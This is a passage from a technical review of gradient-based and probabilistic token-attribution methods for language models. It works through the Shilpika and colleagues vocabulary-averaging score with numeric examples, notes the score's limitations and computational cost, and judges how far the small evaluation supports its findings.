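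*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to measure how each token influences the whole predicted distribution or the model's uncertainty. In token-removal tests across six language models and two datasets, these scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. The scores are closer to a noise estimate with very small noise than to a subset search, although they measure influence on the prediction rather than on a hidden state. In the example of the maximum, any score based only on the gradient would be zero for x₂, however useful x₂ would be without x₁.

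### Averaging over every possible token

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both noise and mask values. To remove a token, they average over every token in the vocabulary that could have stood in its place. For a response r and a prompt p with token p_i at position i, the score is

A_i = log [P(r|p) / P(r|p without the value of p_i)].

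The position stays in the prompt, but its token becomes unknown. A language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so it does not give the second probability directly. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it as follows.

1. Put each vocabulary token w at position i.
2. Multiply the probability of w after the earlier tokens by the probability of the rest of the prompt after w. Divide by the total for all tokens, so that the results add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, this gives the probability of w given the text on both sides.
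3. Calculate the probability of the response with w in the prompt.
4. Average these response probabilities, using the results of step 2 as weights.

Suppose the missing word is equally likely to be "funny", "moving", "dull" or "sad", and the model answers "positive" with probability 0.9 after either of the first two words and 0.1 after either of the last two. The average probability is 0.5, so "funny" scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, for this answer. In a second prompt, where the other words make "funny" 97 per cent likely and each alternative 1 per cent likely, the average is 0.884 and the score is only 0.03 bits. The model might use "funny" in the same way in both prompts, but the second score is lower because the context already makes the word likely.

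Averaged over words and responses, A_i is the mutual information between the token and the response, given the rest of the prompt. An average of zero therefore means that the token adds no information about the response, whereas the entropies of the input-noise estimate have no such natural zero. However, A_i concerns the response rather than the hidden states. It also removes only one token at a time, so either adjective in "very funny and very charming" may score low because the other remains.

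Shilpika and colleagues also calculate how uncertain a token is given the rest of the prompt, and then given both the rest of the prompt and the response. In the example with four equally likely words, the response "positive" lowers this uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.47. The uncertainty given both resembles H(X_i|s), with the response in place of the hidden state. It covers only real tokens and accounts for context, so it avoids two of the main problems with Gaussian noise.

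Like any single observation, a response can also raise the uncertainty. For a prompt about a police officer examining a room, Llama 3.2 1B's response increased the model's uncertainty about the word "police".

The score can be negative if the actual token makes the response less likely than the average replacement does. In one prompt, Llama 3.2 1B received a text labelled "Passage" and gave a muddled answer to a question about a space probe. The second part of the word, "age", had a negative score, and the calculation favoured "entence" in its place. Changing the label to "Sentence" or the nonsense word "Passentence" produced a clearer answer. Searching for a sufficient subset would not have revealed this alternative, because the search only keeps or masks words.

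The study covered eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, but only seven prompts. For most models, tokens with scores near zero were also easy to predict from the rest of the prompt. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were exceptions, which Shilpika and colleagues attribute to poorer training. Seven prompts are too few to establish that explanation, especially as the models also differ in age and training data.

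In tests on six of the models, the new scores beat or came close to five other methods in most cases. Here, too, the method resembles some of the tests, since both replace tokens and measure how the probability of a fixed response changes. The results are encouraging, but they do not show that the scores would do as well against planted answers.

The calculation doesn't require choosing λ, β or a mask value, but it takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires evaluating 3.84 million combinations of position and replacement. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable replacements. This would save most of the computation, but it would miss an unlikely token that would greatly change the response.
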